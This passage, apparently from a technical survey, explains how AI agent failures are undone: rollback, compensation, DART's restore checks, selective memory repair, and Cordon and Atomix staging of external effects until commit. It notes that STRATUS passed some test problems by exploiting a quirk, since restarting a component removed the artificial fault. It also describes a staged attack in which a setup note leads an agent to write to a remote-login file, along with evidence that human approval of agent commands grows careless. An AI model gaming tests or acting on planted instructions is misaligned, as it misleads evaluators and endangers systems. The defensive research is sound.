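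This proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that each repair has a limited number of commands, and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. Exact undo is plausible for much of Kubernetes, the cloud software on which STRATUS operates. Kubernetes stores a description of each service's intended setup and continually adjusts the service to match. The undo agent keeps a stack of earlier descriptions and restores them in reverse order. STRATUS blocks actions it cannot undo or replaces them with recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

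STRATUS therefore mostly performs rollback rather than compensation. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and interactions with outside systems are still difficult to undo exactly, and that some operations need compensation instead.

The no-worsening rule also catches only the harm that the severity score measures. A repair that deleted customer records might trigger no alert, so it could commit. Other agents never see the temporary rise from 15 to 22, but customers may notice the service slowing down or stopping.

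Undo made a large difference in a small test with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Retry without undoing the failed repair | 3 of 13 |
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 |

Retrying alone hardly helped, because each new attempt started with whatever the previous one had broken. The best competing agent solved 6 of the 13. On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved 9, but in 8 problems it exploited a quirk of the test: restarting a failed component removed the artificial fault. Those results are weak evidence that it can repair real systems.

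In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also worked on STRATUS, retested the system with newer models on 90 problems. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the faults, the highest rate in the study, which they attribute to undoing and retrying. Claude Code, a general coding agent, repaired 75.6% with the same model. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS's rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's barely changed, at 76.3%. The study doesn't isolate the cause, but a passing disturbance could make a good repair look harmful and lead STRATUS to undo it.

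### Where compensations come from

RAC accepts compensations from developers and tool providers, and it prompts a language model for one only when neither has supplied one.

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's developer | Can be tested before use | Someone must write and update one for each tool |
| The tool's provider | One definition serves every agent that uses the tool | May leave out inputs, deadlines and fees |
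| A language model | Covers tools for which nobody has prepared | Can look right and be wrong |

A developer can write "to compensate for a charge, call the refund tool with the charge's ID" and test that rule many times before an agent uses it. Writing and testing such rules is practical for the renewal's four steps but tedious for an agent with hundreds of tools. The developer also has to notice when a provider changes its service.

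Perera and colleagues propose an extra label in the Model Context Protocol that lets providers declare compensations. A flight-booking tool, for example, could name a cancellation tool on the same server. This would fill part of the gap that Trofimov and Novikov found in the protocol's standard labels. But the label contains only the tool's name, so unless the developer has specified the inputs, a model still has to work out which earlier result to pass to the cancellation tool. The label also omits how long cancellation remains possible and what it costs.

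A model can fill these gaps from tool descriptions and recorded results, but its mistakes can be hard to spot. For example, many payment services express amounts in cents. If the model tries to refund a $1,200 charge by requesting 1200, the service will return $12.00 and report success. Checking only that the refund tool ran without an error would miss the remaining $1,188.

Perera and colleagues provide some direct evidence on generated compensations by running RAC with pairs chosen by a model and with pairs specified by hand. On the seven problems for which they report both versions, each version succeeded in all 21 of its runs. This is encouraging, but the model-chosen version ran compensations on only one of the seven problems, so the other six show little about whether the model chose correctly. They report no hand-specified result for the flight problem, which did need compensation.

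Every system also had the necessary cancellation tools. The model had to match a booking tool with its cancellation tool, which is easier than working out how to reverse an action without being given a tool for it.

A better test would run each generated compensation and compare the resulting state with the intended one, as GoEX does for files. For payments, the company could use the test mode many providers offer, which moves no real money. It could charge a test card $1,200, run the refund and check the amount returned. This would expose the error with cents before the agent handled a real payment.

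## Undoing a step that later work depends on

Compensating in reverse order suits a task that has failed as a whole. Often, though, only one early step is wrong, and a company would like to undo just that step. Whether it can do so safely depends on who has used the step's result since.

### Cascading rollback in databases

Suppose transaction A moves a customer's paid-until date to the end of 2027. Before A commits, transaction B reads the new date and adds a loyalty discount based on it. If A then rolls back, the renewal behind the discount never happened, so the database has to roll back B too. Database engineers call this a cascading rollback. A cascade can reach transactions that share no data with the one that failed. The UNSW lecture slides *Properties of Schedules* (2021) give an example in which one transaction has to abort because it read from a second, which had read from a third.

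If B has already committed when A fails, the database has no good option. Leaving B alone keeps a discount calculated from a date that officially never existed, and rolling B back breaks the promise that committed work is permanent. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), in *The Problem*, the opening chapter of a textbook, explain how databases avoid this by restricting the order in which transactions read, write and commit:

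| Type of schedule | Rule | What the rule prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recoverable | A transaction commits only after every transaction it read from has committed | Having to undo committed work |
| Cascadeless | A transaction reads only committed data | Cascading rollbacks |
| Strict | A transaction also never overwrites uncommitted data | Restoring the wrong old value |

In a recoverable schedule, B can't commit until A commits, and B still has to roll back if A does. Since one failure could force any number of other transactions to roll back, most databases let transactions read only committed data. The strict rule also prevents a rollback from erasing another transaction's later change. For example, if A changes the date from 2026 to 2027 and B then changes it to 2028 and commits, rolling back A by writing 2026 would erase B's change.

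These rules work because the database handles all the reads and writes that create dependencies. Bernstein and colleagues describe an exception, in which a user reads uncommitted output on a screen and enters a decision based on it into another transaction. The database has no record of this link. It can hold back output until commit, but not if the user must answer a question about that output before the transaction can commit.

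### Why agents meet the problem again

An agent's task usually commits in stages, so later steps, other agents and people may already have used a step's result by the time someone finds a mistake in it. In the renewal, the agent's receipt includes the new paid-until date, and another agent might have added the $1,200 to a revenue forecast.

Agents also make dependencies harder to trace. A language model receives its whole context as input, so any earlier tool result in that context may have influenced a later step, even if the step copied nothing from it. If recovery software treated every later step as dependent, undoing one step would mean undoing every step after it.

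Making later steps wait for earlier ones to commit, as databases do, helps when several agents work at once. For example, Lyu and colleagues hold an agent's irreversible calls until the agents ordered before it have committed. But waiting doesn't help if someone discovers a mistake in an earlier step a week after it committed.

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant with two subtasks. The first checks three people's calendars and proposes meeting times. The second picks a time and sends invitations. After the invitations have gone out, the proposals turn out to have come from an outdated copy of a calendar. The assistant's software can easily restore the checkpoint from before the proposals and try again, but the invitations are still in people's inboxes, and the new proposals may not include the time they give.

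### DART's conditions for a restore

DART is recovery software for agents that follow an explicit map of states and permitted transitions. It saves checkpoints separately for each subtask. When a subtask fails, DART looks for a recoverable boundary, a point from which the subtask can resume without disturbing the work around it. The boundary must pass four tests:

- Decidable: the software can tell exactly which run of which subtask it is restoring. In one scheduling case, the agent had filled the same slot twice, and restoring the older attempt would have erased a corrected choice of Friday.
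- Closed: the subtask had finished a coherent piece of work and its output was complete. A navigation agent's map may let it move to the next stop before the user has chosen a place for this one, but that point fails the test.
- Separable: resuming from that point repeats work only inside the failed subtask.
- Controllable: the policy on effects allows the software to go back past that point.

Even a checkpoint at such a boundary can become unsafe because of what has happened since, so DART applies two vetoes before restoring it. It rejects the restore if another subtask has used the failed subtask's output and committed. To find such subtasks, it compares the data that each one reads and writes. If *W*(*p*) is what subtask *p* writes and *R*(*q*) is what subtask *q* reads, DART treats *q* as depending on *p* whenever the two sets overlap:

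*W*(*p*) ∩ *R*(*q*) ≠ ∅

In the calendar case, one subtask writes the list of times and the other reads it, so DART does not roll back the proposals alone. DART also rejects a restore that would cross an effect its policy marks as irreversible, such as a submitted form.

DART restores the most recent checkpoint that passes, or reruns the whole task if none does. A complete rerun is safe only when the task's effects are harmless to repeat, although Yang and colleagues call it always safe. Rerunning the scheduling task could send a second set of invitations while the first was still in effect. After a refusal, someone should therefore deal with the committed effects before the task restarts.

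### The argument for refusing

Yang and colleagues argue that a sound recovery system must refuse some restores that it could easily carry out:

1. Subtask *p* produces a result, which subtask *q* uses before committing.
2. What *q* committed is valid only if *p*'s result stands.
3. The system rolls back *p* and leaves *q* as it is.
4. *p*'s old result is no longer part of the task's history, so nothing supports what *q* committed.
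5. The recovered task therefore may not match any valid run.

The paper concludes that a system that permits every mechanically possible restore will produce invalid executions when committed work depends on the undone step. Its formal theorem makes the weaker claim that such a system cannot guarantee a valid outcome. For example, the retry might propose the meeting time already in the invitations, in which case the outcome would still be valid.

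The theorem also does not apply to systems that compensate for *q* or roll it back together with *p*. The assistant could therefore still correct the mistake in *p* by withdrawing the invitations, finding new times and inviting everyone again. It can't repair the proposals without also dealing with the invitations.

### How DART performed

Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks. In 21 cases, recovery had to preserve work that the agent had already committed. They ran each case five times and compared DART with restarting the failed subtask and with rerunning everything. The last two columns of the table show the median number of repeated actions.

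| Task | Cases | Restarting the failed subtask | Full rerun | DART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation | 8 | Never succeeded | 18 | 1 |
| Scheduling | 7 | Never succeeded | 29 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 6 | Never succeeded | 16.5 | 2 |

DART and the full rerun succeeded every time. A cruder method, which returned to a fixed earlier state, also succeeded on the navigation and diagnosis tasks and repeated only 4 or 5 actions. In 12 ordinary cases, four for each kind of task, every method worked and DART repeated as many actions as the other local methods.

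DART's advantage here comes mostly from resuming at a later point. In one scheduling case, the agent submitted the schedule, then failed while displaying the result. DART resumed after the submission and repeated one action, whereas a full rerun repeated 26. This held with models from five families. On a navigation case, DART's success rate fell to 80% with one of the five.

In a separate demonstration, closer to the calendar problem, the researchers tried to roll back the choice of one time slot after the agent had used it to choose another slot and finalise the schedule. DART's check blocked the rollback. When they switched the check off, the rollback went ahead and discarded both the second slot choice and the finalised schedule.

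The researchers also built a restore method on LangGraph, an agent framework with checkpoints. They compared it with DART on four navigation and four scheduling cases, running each case five times. In the scheduling cases with committed work, LangGraph's restore failed every time, while DART succeeded. Both methods succeeded in all the other cases. But another table in the paper gives LangGraph a 100% success rate on a scheduling set that was meant to balance cases with and without committed work, and the paper does not explain the difference. The results show that an ordinary checkpoint can fail in this way but give little idea of how often it does.

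An audit covered 47 recovery attempts, including some in data processing and travel planning. DART allowed 35 and refused 12, five because of committed work and seven because of irreversible effects. The audit found no unsafe restores and no needless refusals. The sample was not random, and even if it had been, finding no unsafe restores in 35 would be compatible with a true rate of about 8%. The researchers also wrote the specifications that defined a safe result.

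DART depends on people to review its boundaries, the inputs and outputs of each subtask, and the policy on effects. Navigation, scheduling and diagnosis each needed ten reviewed boundary points. In the only timed session, one of the paper's authors took 27 minutes to review the scheduling configuration. If a reviewer leaves out an input, DART can miss a dependency and allow an unsafe restore.

DART also reacts only to visible failures, such as a timeout or a missing value. An outdated calendar can produce a plausible list of times without raising an error, so something else has to detect the mistake before DART can react. And many general-purpose agents have no explicit map of states for anyone to review.

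### Undoing only what depended on the mistake

A system can undo the faulty step together with everything that depended on it, instead of refusing. *Fine-grained Causal Reversibility for Asynchronous Channel-based Programming* (2026) defines this for programs that exchange messages. When asked to undo an action, the system adds the later actions that depend on it to a list, then undoes everything on the list. Unrelated actions stay, even if they happened later.

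*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents' beliefs. When a premise turns out to be false, the system deactivates every belief derived from it and reinstates only those it can justify without the premise.

Selective undo requires a record of what each action relied on. Ding and colleagues note that software must record these dependencies when the agent acts, because otherwise it cannot trace the consequences later.

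Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested selective undo on agents with long-term memory. Their method starts after someone has identified a faulty memory:

1. It builds a graph of the memories, tool results and conclusions that each step used.
2. It follows the graph from the faulty memory to every step that may depend on it.
3. It keeps any conclusion, plan or answer that also has an independent trusted source.
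4. It deletes the faulty memory and invalidates the unsupported steps.
5. It reruns the invalidated steps that could affect the final answer.

Suppose the renewal agent's memory wrongly records that a customer prefers yearly billing. The agent has to reconsider its choice of a yearly plan because that choice depends on the memory. It keeps a correction to the customer's postal address, which doesn't depend on the memory. However, the test for independent support is lenient. If a travel plan sets a destination and a budget, one sound source for the destination is enough to keep both, even if the budget has none.

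The researchers compared methods on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases using GPT-4o. After each successful repair, they asked the agent the same question again to see whether the error returned. The fourth column below combines the second and third.

| Repair method | Correct after repair | Error returned, among repaired cases | Correct both times | Model calls per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
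| Selective undo and rerun | 85.3% | 26.6% | 62.6% | 5.7 |
| Selective undo, but rerun every step possible | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| A model judges what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 67.9% | 9.8 |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 32.7% | 4.0 |

Selective undo gave the most correct answers immediately after repair and preserved all the sound memories. But when the answer also had to stay correct, having a model judge what to repair worked better, and rerunning more steps worked better still, though it took four times as many model calls. Results were weakest for outdated memories, where the error returned in 78.1% of repaired cases.

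The test also provides little evidence about chains of memories. Of 143 memories that might have inherited an error, the method classified 141 as having independent support and removed none. The method also can't reverse external effects, such as a charge for the yearly plan.

### Rewind, repair and replay

Restoring a whole snapshot removes every later step inside the system boundary along with the mistake, so none of those steps is left depending on something that was undone. But it also erases legitimate work that never depended on the mistake, just as restoring a whole database to an earlier time does.

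Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a classic solution for an email server. Suppose an administrator sets up a spam filter incorrectly, and the server loses mail for several hours. Restoring a backup removes the bad setting but also everything users have received or filed since. Brown and Patterson's system instead works in three steps:

1. Rewind: it restores the entire server, including the operating system, to a time before the mistake.
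2. Repair: the administrator corrects the filter or makes any other change.
3. Replay: it carries out all the later mail deliveries and user requests again on the repaired server.

The system logs what users intended to do, such as delete a message, rather than the resulting changes to bytes on the disk, because replaying those changes could overwrite the repair. A separate program in front of the server records each request before the server processes it, so the log includes valid mail that the misconfigured server rejected. The system also gives each message a permanent identifier, because the server's message numbers can change.

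After a repair, users may find that messages they have read are different or missing. The system compares what each user originally saw with what the replay produces. If a corrected filter removes a message that someone has read, the system puts an explanation in that person's mailbox. If a user deleted a message after reading it and the repair changes its text, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again. This partly solves the textbook's problem of dependencies that pass through people, but it covers only decisions made inside the mail system.

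Effects outside the system are harder to handle. A sender who has received a final notice that a message could not be delivered may have acted on that notice, so the replay does not deliver the message. When delivery fails, the system immediately tells the sender that it will keep trying, then typically waits four hours before sending the final notice, to leave time for repairs.

Brown and Patterson tested the system with a simulated peak load of 10,000 users. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mainly because of a workaround for the storage hardware. The hardware's built-in restore took eight seconds. Replay ran 1.3 times as fast as the original activity, so recovering an hour of work would take about 46 minutes. With 500 users, replay ran 29 times as fast as the original activity.

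The company in the renewal example could use the same approach to restore its database, fix the missing cancellation check and replay other customers' requests, but it would need to keep the replay from contacting the payment provider again. Brown and Patterson largely avoided this problem because their server received and stored mail but did not make payments.

### Replay when the model is unpredictable

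A recorded request to delete a particular message means the same thing on the repaired server. A request to an agent, such as "renew today's subscriptions", doesn't specify each action, so the actions depend on the model's output. Replay software can either reuse the agent's recorded tool calls or run the model again to generate them.

Reusing the recorded calls repeats the agent's earlier decisions, which may be wrong after the repair. If the repair restores missing cancellations to the database, the recorded calls will still renew those customers' subscriptions. Bernstein and colleagues made the same point about human input. When a database reruns a transaction, it can't reuse the user's earlier answers, because the user may now see different information.

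Asking the model again takes account of the repair but may also change decisions that were right. Researchers can reduce this variation by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next piece of text. Even then, as Zheng and colleagues point out, rounding differences in the graphics processors can change its output. If each of 40 steps independently had a 98% chance of coming out the same, the whole replay would match the original only about 45% of the time:

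0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.446

According to *Safe to Resume?*, how much this matters depends on how tightly the restored state limits the next action. A saved instruction to "complete the renewal" leaves far more room for variation than one to charge a particular card $1,200, which leaves little. The paper also warns about times the agent never recorded. An agent that replays "renew today's subscriptions" the next morning may process a different list of customers. Brown and Patterson prevented this by converting relative times to absolute ones before logging a request.

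Their method of detecting inconsistencies is also less useful for agents. A model may word the same email differently each time, so an exact comparison would flag many harmless changes. And cancelling every destructive action that followed a changed result could cancel much of an agent's run, since each later step takes the changed context as input.

A practical compromise is to rerun the model only where the repair has changed its inputs, much as Wang and colleagues' selective method does. The renewal system could keep the recorded decisions for customers whose records have not changed and rerun the model for those whose cancellations were restored. Their cards have already been charged, so the model should now decide whether to issue a refund rather than whether to make the charge.

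## Holding external effects back until commit

The company has to refund a mistaken renewal only because the charge went out before anyone had checked the whole task. Jim Gray's rule of deferring real actions until the transaction commits avoids this. The agent's software records the charge and the receipt as staged effects and holds them while the agent works. If the task passes its checks, the software releases them. Otherwise, it deletes the two records, and nothing is sent to the bank or the customer.

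Ordinary web applications have a version of this called the transactional outbox. When a program updates a customer's row, it also writes the outgoing email to a database table in the same transaction. A separate program sends the committed messages. ROLLBACK removes the email along with the update, so a "thank you for renewing" message is not sent if the transaction fails. But the pattern covers only one database and the messages a programmer planned for, while an agent also edits files and decides what to send as it works.

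### How Cordon stages a task

Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues that sits between a model and its tools, extends the outbox to an agent's whole task. It intercepts each tool call just before the call would run, when the arguments are final but nothing has happened yet. In the renewal, it would work like this:

1. The agent asks to edit the configuration file. Cordon makes the edit in shadow state, a private version of the workspace. The agent can read its own change there, while the live server keeps the old file.
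2. The agent asks to charge $1,200 and email the receipt. Cordon places both requests in an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results it draws on, whether the agent has authority to send it, and an idempotency key (an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request).
3. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the task as a whole.
4. If the task passes, Cordon moves the edit to the live server and releases the charge and the receipt. If it fails, Cordon discards the shadow state and cancels the outbox entries.

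The prototype keeps shadow copies of files, so the customer's database row would need a transaction or branch of its own.

To find out which files a shell command changes, Cordon copies the workspace to a temporary folder, adds the task's earlier changes, and runs the command there. It blocks network access unless the tool has declared a need for it. Cordon turns every file the command changed into a staged write. Copying the workspace makes commands start more slowly in large projects.

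The check in step 3 uses a record of which results came from which. In the earlier example of an agent that summarises logs containing an API key, Cordon links the log to the summary and the summary to the message. It can therefore stop the message even if the summary rewords or encodes the key, which a filter searching outgoing text for the key would miss. Other rules block changes to sensitive files that are justified by untrusted text, and tasks that would delete more files than the policy allows.

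### The commit condition

Chen and colleagues state what must be true before a task commits:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *Cₜ*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *T* is the task's transaction, *E* its external effects, and *W* and *D* its local writes and deletions. *Cₜ* stands for the constraints at time *t*, which are what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do and what the policy allows. A task may commit only if it satisfies these constraints, all its external effects are still held back, and the system can still reverse its local changes.

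The time *t* matters in a long task because a task that was valid when the agent started becomes invalid if the user withdraws the renewal request while the agent is working. The other two parts make sure that the task can still be cancelled. For instance, if a plug-in has already sent the receipt, Cordon can't simply drop the task.

The condition doesn't guarantee that a released effect will succeed. Cordon can make all the local changes live at once, but it has to send and track each external effect separately. The bank could decline the card after the new configuration is already live, and the company would then need a compensating action for the file, as in a saga.

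### Crashes during a task

Before committing, Cordon writes a manifest, which lists the staged file changes, the planned deletions and the waiting effects. After a crash, its next move depends on how far the task had got:

| State at the crash | What Cordon does |
| --- | --- |
| Prepared, with no record of any execution | Aborts the task |
| Executing, with some steps recorded | Asks a person to review it, because it cannot tell how far a command got |
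| Validating | Repeats the validation |
| Manifest written, commit unfinished | Finishes the commit if the staged files and their targets still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
| Committed or aborted | Leaves the local state alone and deals with any unfinished outbox entries |

After a crash, waiting and cancelled outbox entries keep their status. Entries that Cordon had already sent are harder to handle, and it resends one only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed. Otherwise the outcome is unknown, and Cordon marks the entry for review.

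### Cordon's results

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows, one for each pairing of nine kinds of existing defence (such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output scanners) with five kinds of risk (such as leaking a secret or deleting many files). Without protection, the agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Simplified versions of the existing defences stopped 14, missed 26, and detected 5 only after the effect had committed. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

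In one workflow, an agent investigating a fault in an online checkout reads a setup note and runs a routine helper command, which adds data to a file that controls remote logins. Inspecting the request would show only an ordinary command, but Cordon detects the staged write to a sensitive file.

The result of 45 out of 45 shows that the mechanism works as its designers intended. It is weaker evidence of how many real attacks the mechanism would stop, because the same researchers wrote the workflows, the rules and the stand-ins for the other defences. Each workflow also tested only one existing defence against one risk, so a company that combined several defences might stop more than 14.

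Staging did not seem to interfere with harmless work. On a subset of one standard benchmark, agents completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of another, they completed every task with or without it. Discarding the shadow state took about 4 milliseconds and left nothing behind in any of 15 trials. Git's most thorough clean-up failed in 3 of the 15 because it did not restore file permissions.

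### Two agents and one customer

Cordon decides whether one task may commit. When several agents work at once, a task can pass its own checks while another agent is about to change the facts that the task relies on. Atomix, by Mohammadi and colleagues, deals with this by also making a task wait for earlier work on the same data.

Atomix gives each piece of work an epoch, a number that fixes its place in the order. Each resource, such as a customer's row, has a frontier. When the frontier reaches *e*, all work on that resource with an epoch below *e* has finished. The software that runs the agents moves the frontier forward. Once an agent's task will read and change nothing more, that software seals the transaction, and Atomix rejects any later additions. A sealed transaction *T* commits only when

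frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or may change,

where *e*(*T*) is the highest epoch among its recorded reads and effects.

Suppose agent A is entering a customer's cancellation at epoch 5, and agent B starts renewing the same customer at epoch 8. Atomix also counts the changes to each resource, and the customer's row is at version 12.

| Event | Row's frontier | Row's version | B's charge and receipt |
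| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B reads the row and requests the charge and the receipt | 5 | 12 | Held |
| The software seals B's transaction | 5 | 12 | Held, because 5 < 8 |
| A commits the cancellation | 8 | 13 | Held |
| Atomix finds that B relied on version 12 | 8 | 13 | Discarded |

Atomix then has B retry, and B now reads the cancellation. If A had given up without changing the row, the data B had read would still be current, and Atomix would release the charge. A third agent renewing a different customer doesn't wait for A, because each row has its own frontier.

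In a test of Atomix, four agents handled the same shop orders, some cancelling an order while others changed its address. Without coordination, the agents produced about five contradictory results per run. With Atomix, they produced none. Locking the whole workflow also prevented contradictions, but it added 112 milliseconds of waiting, and 45 milliseconds even when the agents worked on different orders.

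The version check can be stricter than necessary. If A had only corrected the customer's postcode, Atomix would still make B start again. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) compares such checks with checks on only the facts that determine whether an action is right. In its example, an agent plans to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. A routine audit note and a failed validation both raise the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion wrong.

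### Task success and leaked messages

Holding back effects and helping agents finish more tasks are separate benefits, supported by different evidence. To measure task success, Mohammadi and colleagues gave every tool call a 30% chance of a fault, such as a lost reply or a duplicate delivery. This rate is meant as a stress test, not an estimate of normal conditions. The table shows the share of tasks that each method completed without leaving stray effects.

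| Benchmark | Atomix | Restore a checkpoint and replay | Saga | No transactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 57% | 53% | 7% | 0% |
| WebArena (websites) | 57.2% | 53.2% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 37.0% | 37.1% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Restoring a checkpoint did about as well as Atomix on all three benchmarks. The paper's test procedure describes retrying after a fault for these two methods but not for sagas or the agent without transactions, which may explain much of the gap between the two groups.

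It is also unclear which faults give Atomix its advantage over sagas. In a τ-bench run where the only faults were lost replies, Atomix beat sagas by 63% to 43%, while with only duplicate deliveries sagas were slightly ahead. In a separate simulation, however, both completed 98% of tasks with lost replies, while with duplicate deliveries Atomix completed every task and sagas completed 17%.

The email test, which forced tasks to abort for five reasons, makes a much stronger case for holding effects. Of 500 messages that should not have gone out, all 500 were sent without transactions, 400 with sagas, 200 with checkpoint restores and none with Atomix.

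Every method also delivered all 500 messages it should have sent, so Atomix did not prevent leaks by blocking everything. For each reason, a method leaked either every message or none, so the test covers five distinct cases, not 500 independent ones. Two other methods that hold messages also leaked none, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

A task with several held effects can still fail partway through release, because the software has to send them one after the other. If the receipt fails to send after the charge has gone through, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects were sent and which were not. As in a saga, the charge should go before the receipt.

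### What the guarantee assumes

Staging guarantees that a rejected task has no external effects if three conditions hold, none of which is automatic: every effect passes through the staging system, each tool is described correctly, and the policy rejects every task it should.

An agent can bypass the outbox unintentionally, for example by using a plug-in that opens its own connection to the mail service. Cordon, by Chen and colleagues, either rejects tools that can't report their effects or records that the effect crossed the boundary, but neither measure helps when a tool has effects it doesn't disclose.

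Descriptions go wrong too. Developers have to tell Atomix which data a tool touches and what kind of effect it has. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced mistakes on purpose and ran 200 trials of each:

| Mistake in the tool's description | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Lists more data than the tool touches | No errors, but more waiting |
| Lists less data than the tool touches | 66 contradictory results |
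| Gives the wrong kind of effect | 17 irreversible effects leaked |
| Omits the compensation | 35 irreversible effects leaked, with an alert |

In the email test, labelling the email as something other than irreversible let 300 of the 500 messages out. A developer who is unsure should therefore list too much data rather than too little, and treat the effect as irreversible.

The policy is the hardest of the three to get right. In a test of 22 tasks whose results were wrong in substance, Atomix committed all 22 because it had no definition of a correct result. With a check written for those tasks, it committed none. Renewing a cancelled subscription is this kind of mistake. Atomix would hold the $1,200 charge, find no conflict and release it, unless someone had written a rule to check for cancellations.

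Atomix also relies on the software that moves the frontiers. In a test where that software moved them too early, all 200 transactions committed out of order.

### When the agent needs the reply

The main limit of staging is that a held call gets no real reply. While a charge waits in the outbox, the agent can't learn from the payment provider whether the bank accepted the card, or get the transaction number for the receipt. An agent booking travel has a worse problem, since it can't sensibly choose a hotel until it knows which flight it got.

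One response is to hold the later steps too. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes agents that start work before all the information has arrived. Their software holds unsafe tool calls until a commit point, then starts each one when the calls it depends on have finished. If it cancels a call, it also cancels every call that needed the result. The receipt would wait for the charge, and would be cancelled if the charge was. This works when the remaining steps are already settled, but it doesn't let the agent react to a declined card before the commit.

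There are four partial ways around the problem, and they give the agent different amounts of information:

| Technique | What the agent learns before commit | What cancelling leaves behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reservation | The item is available and reserved | Possibly a fee |
| Card authorisation | The bank has approved the amount | A temporary hold on the customer's money |
| Delayed sending | The message is in a queue | Nothing, if someone cancels in time |
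| Placeholder result | Nothing from the outside service | Work based on a wrong guess |

Some services split an action into three operations, a pattern called try-confirm-cancel. "Try" reserves the item, "confirm" completes the purchase, and "cancel" releases the item. An agent can reserve a flight, get a real reference number, and plan the rest of the trip around that flight.

A reservation is still an external effect, though a smaller one than a purchase. While the agent holds the last seat on a flight, nobody else can buy it, and a customer who books elsewhere doesn't come back when the agent cancels. An agent that reserves rooms at ten hotels to compare them can turn customers away from all ten.

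A $1,200 card payment can happen in two stages. During authorisation, the payment provider asks the customer's bank to approve the amount and set it aside. During capture, the provider collects the money. If the company cancels before capture, no payment takes place, so there is nothing to refund.

For the renewal, the agent could authorise the charge first to learn whether the card works. Its software would then check for a cancellation, commit the file and the row, capture the $1,200 and send the receipt. If it found last week's cancellation, it would release the authorisation instead.

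The customer may still notice an authorisation, because the $1,200 can appear as a pending charge. On a debit card, that money may be unavailable for rent until the bank releases it. An authorisation also expires, so it suits a task that takes minutes better than one that waits two weeks for a manager. It confirms only that the bank will pay, not that the customer still wants the subscription.

Gmail's undo button works by delaying each message, then sending it unless someone has cancelled it. An outbox instead holds the message until a check passes. A delay is simpler because it needs no policy for what may be sent, but it protects only against mistakes that someone notices before the delay ends.

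A two-hour delay on receipts would have been long enough for the employee to stop the renewal receipt, and few customers would mind. The same delay would make a login code useless. A company therefore has to set the delay separately for each kind of message, based on how soon the recipient needs it and how long it usually takes to notice a mistake.

**Placeholder results.** When Atomix holds an email, it tells the agent that the message is queued. This is accurate and usually enough, because few later steps depend on the mail server's response. For the renewal's charge, the software could give the agent a placeholder for the transaction number. The agent would put the placeholder in the receipt, and the software would replace it with the real number after the charge went through. The software should still tell the agent that the charge is pending, or the agent may report that the customer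 has paid.

Some systems go further and guess the reply. In *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), the model saves time with slow tools by predicting a tool's result, for instance that the call will succeed, and working out its next step while the tool is still running. When the real result arrives, the software keeps that step only if the guess was close enough. But the software can't check the guess until the tool has run, so it can't check a guess about a held charge until commit.

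Acting on a guess can be dangerous. *Speculative Actions* (2025) restricts speculation to cases where a system can reverse or repair a wrong guess. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) allows a step to run on a guess in three cases: it has no side effects, running it again with the right input overwrites the first result, or its external effect stays staged until the guess has passed a check. It rules out any other step, such as a tool call that charges a card immediately, even if the guess would probably save a lot of time.

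### Human approval at release

An outbox is a natural place to ask a person for approval, because the exact amount and recipient are known, the file changes are ready to inspect, and one request can cover the whole task. In Cordon, an approval applies to one item, one action, one destination and a limited time, so approval to send one receipt doesn't cover others. Chen and colleagues recorded 45 approvals for the 45 risky workflows when their test setup approved everything. Stopping a workflow before commit can therefore mean asking a person to decide, and the protection then depends on that decision.

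Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the agent's own. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

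The testers had none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing manual approval with that classifier as the default. Even so, the decline during a session fits what software practitioners report. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 of them about how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

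The same habits appear in reports of actual damage. Among the 290 reports of agents misusing file access that Zhong and colleagues collected, problems with user review played a part in 105. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

Asking for approval less often may help. According to Anthropic, users reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but 39% of its plans. People seem to look harder at an occasional large decision than at one of many small ones, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. A single request to release a finished task is more like a plan approval than a permission request.

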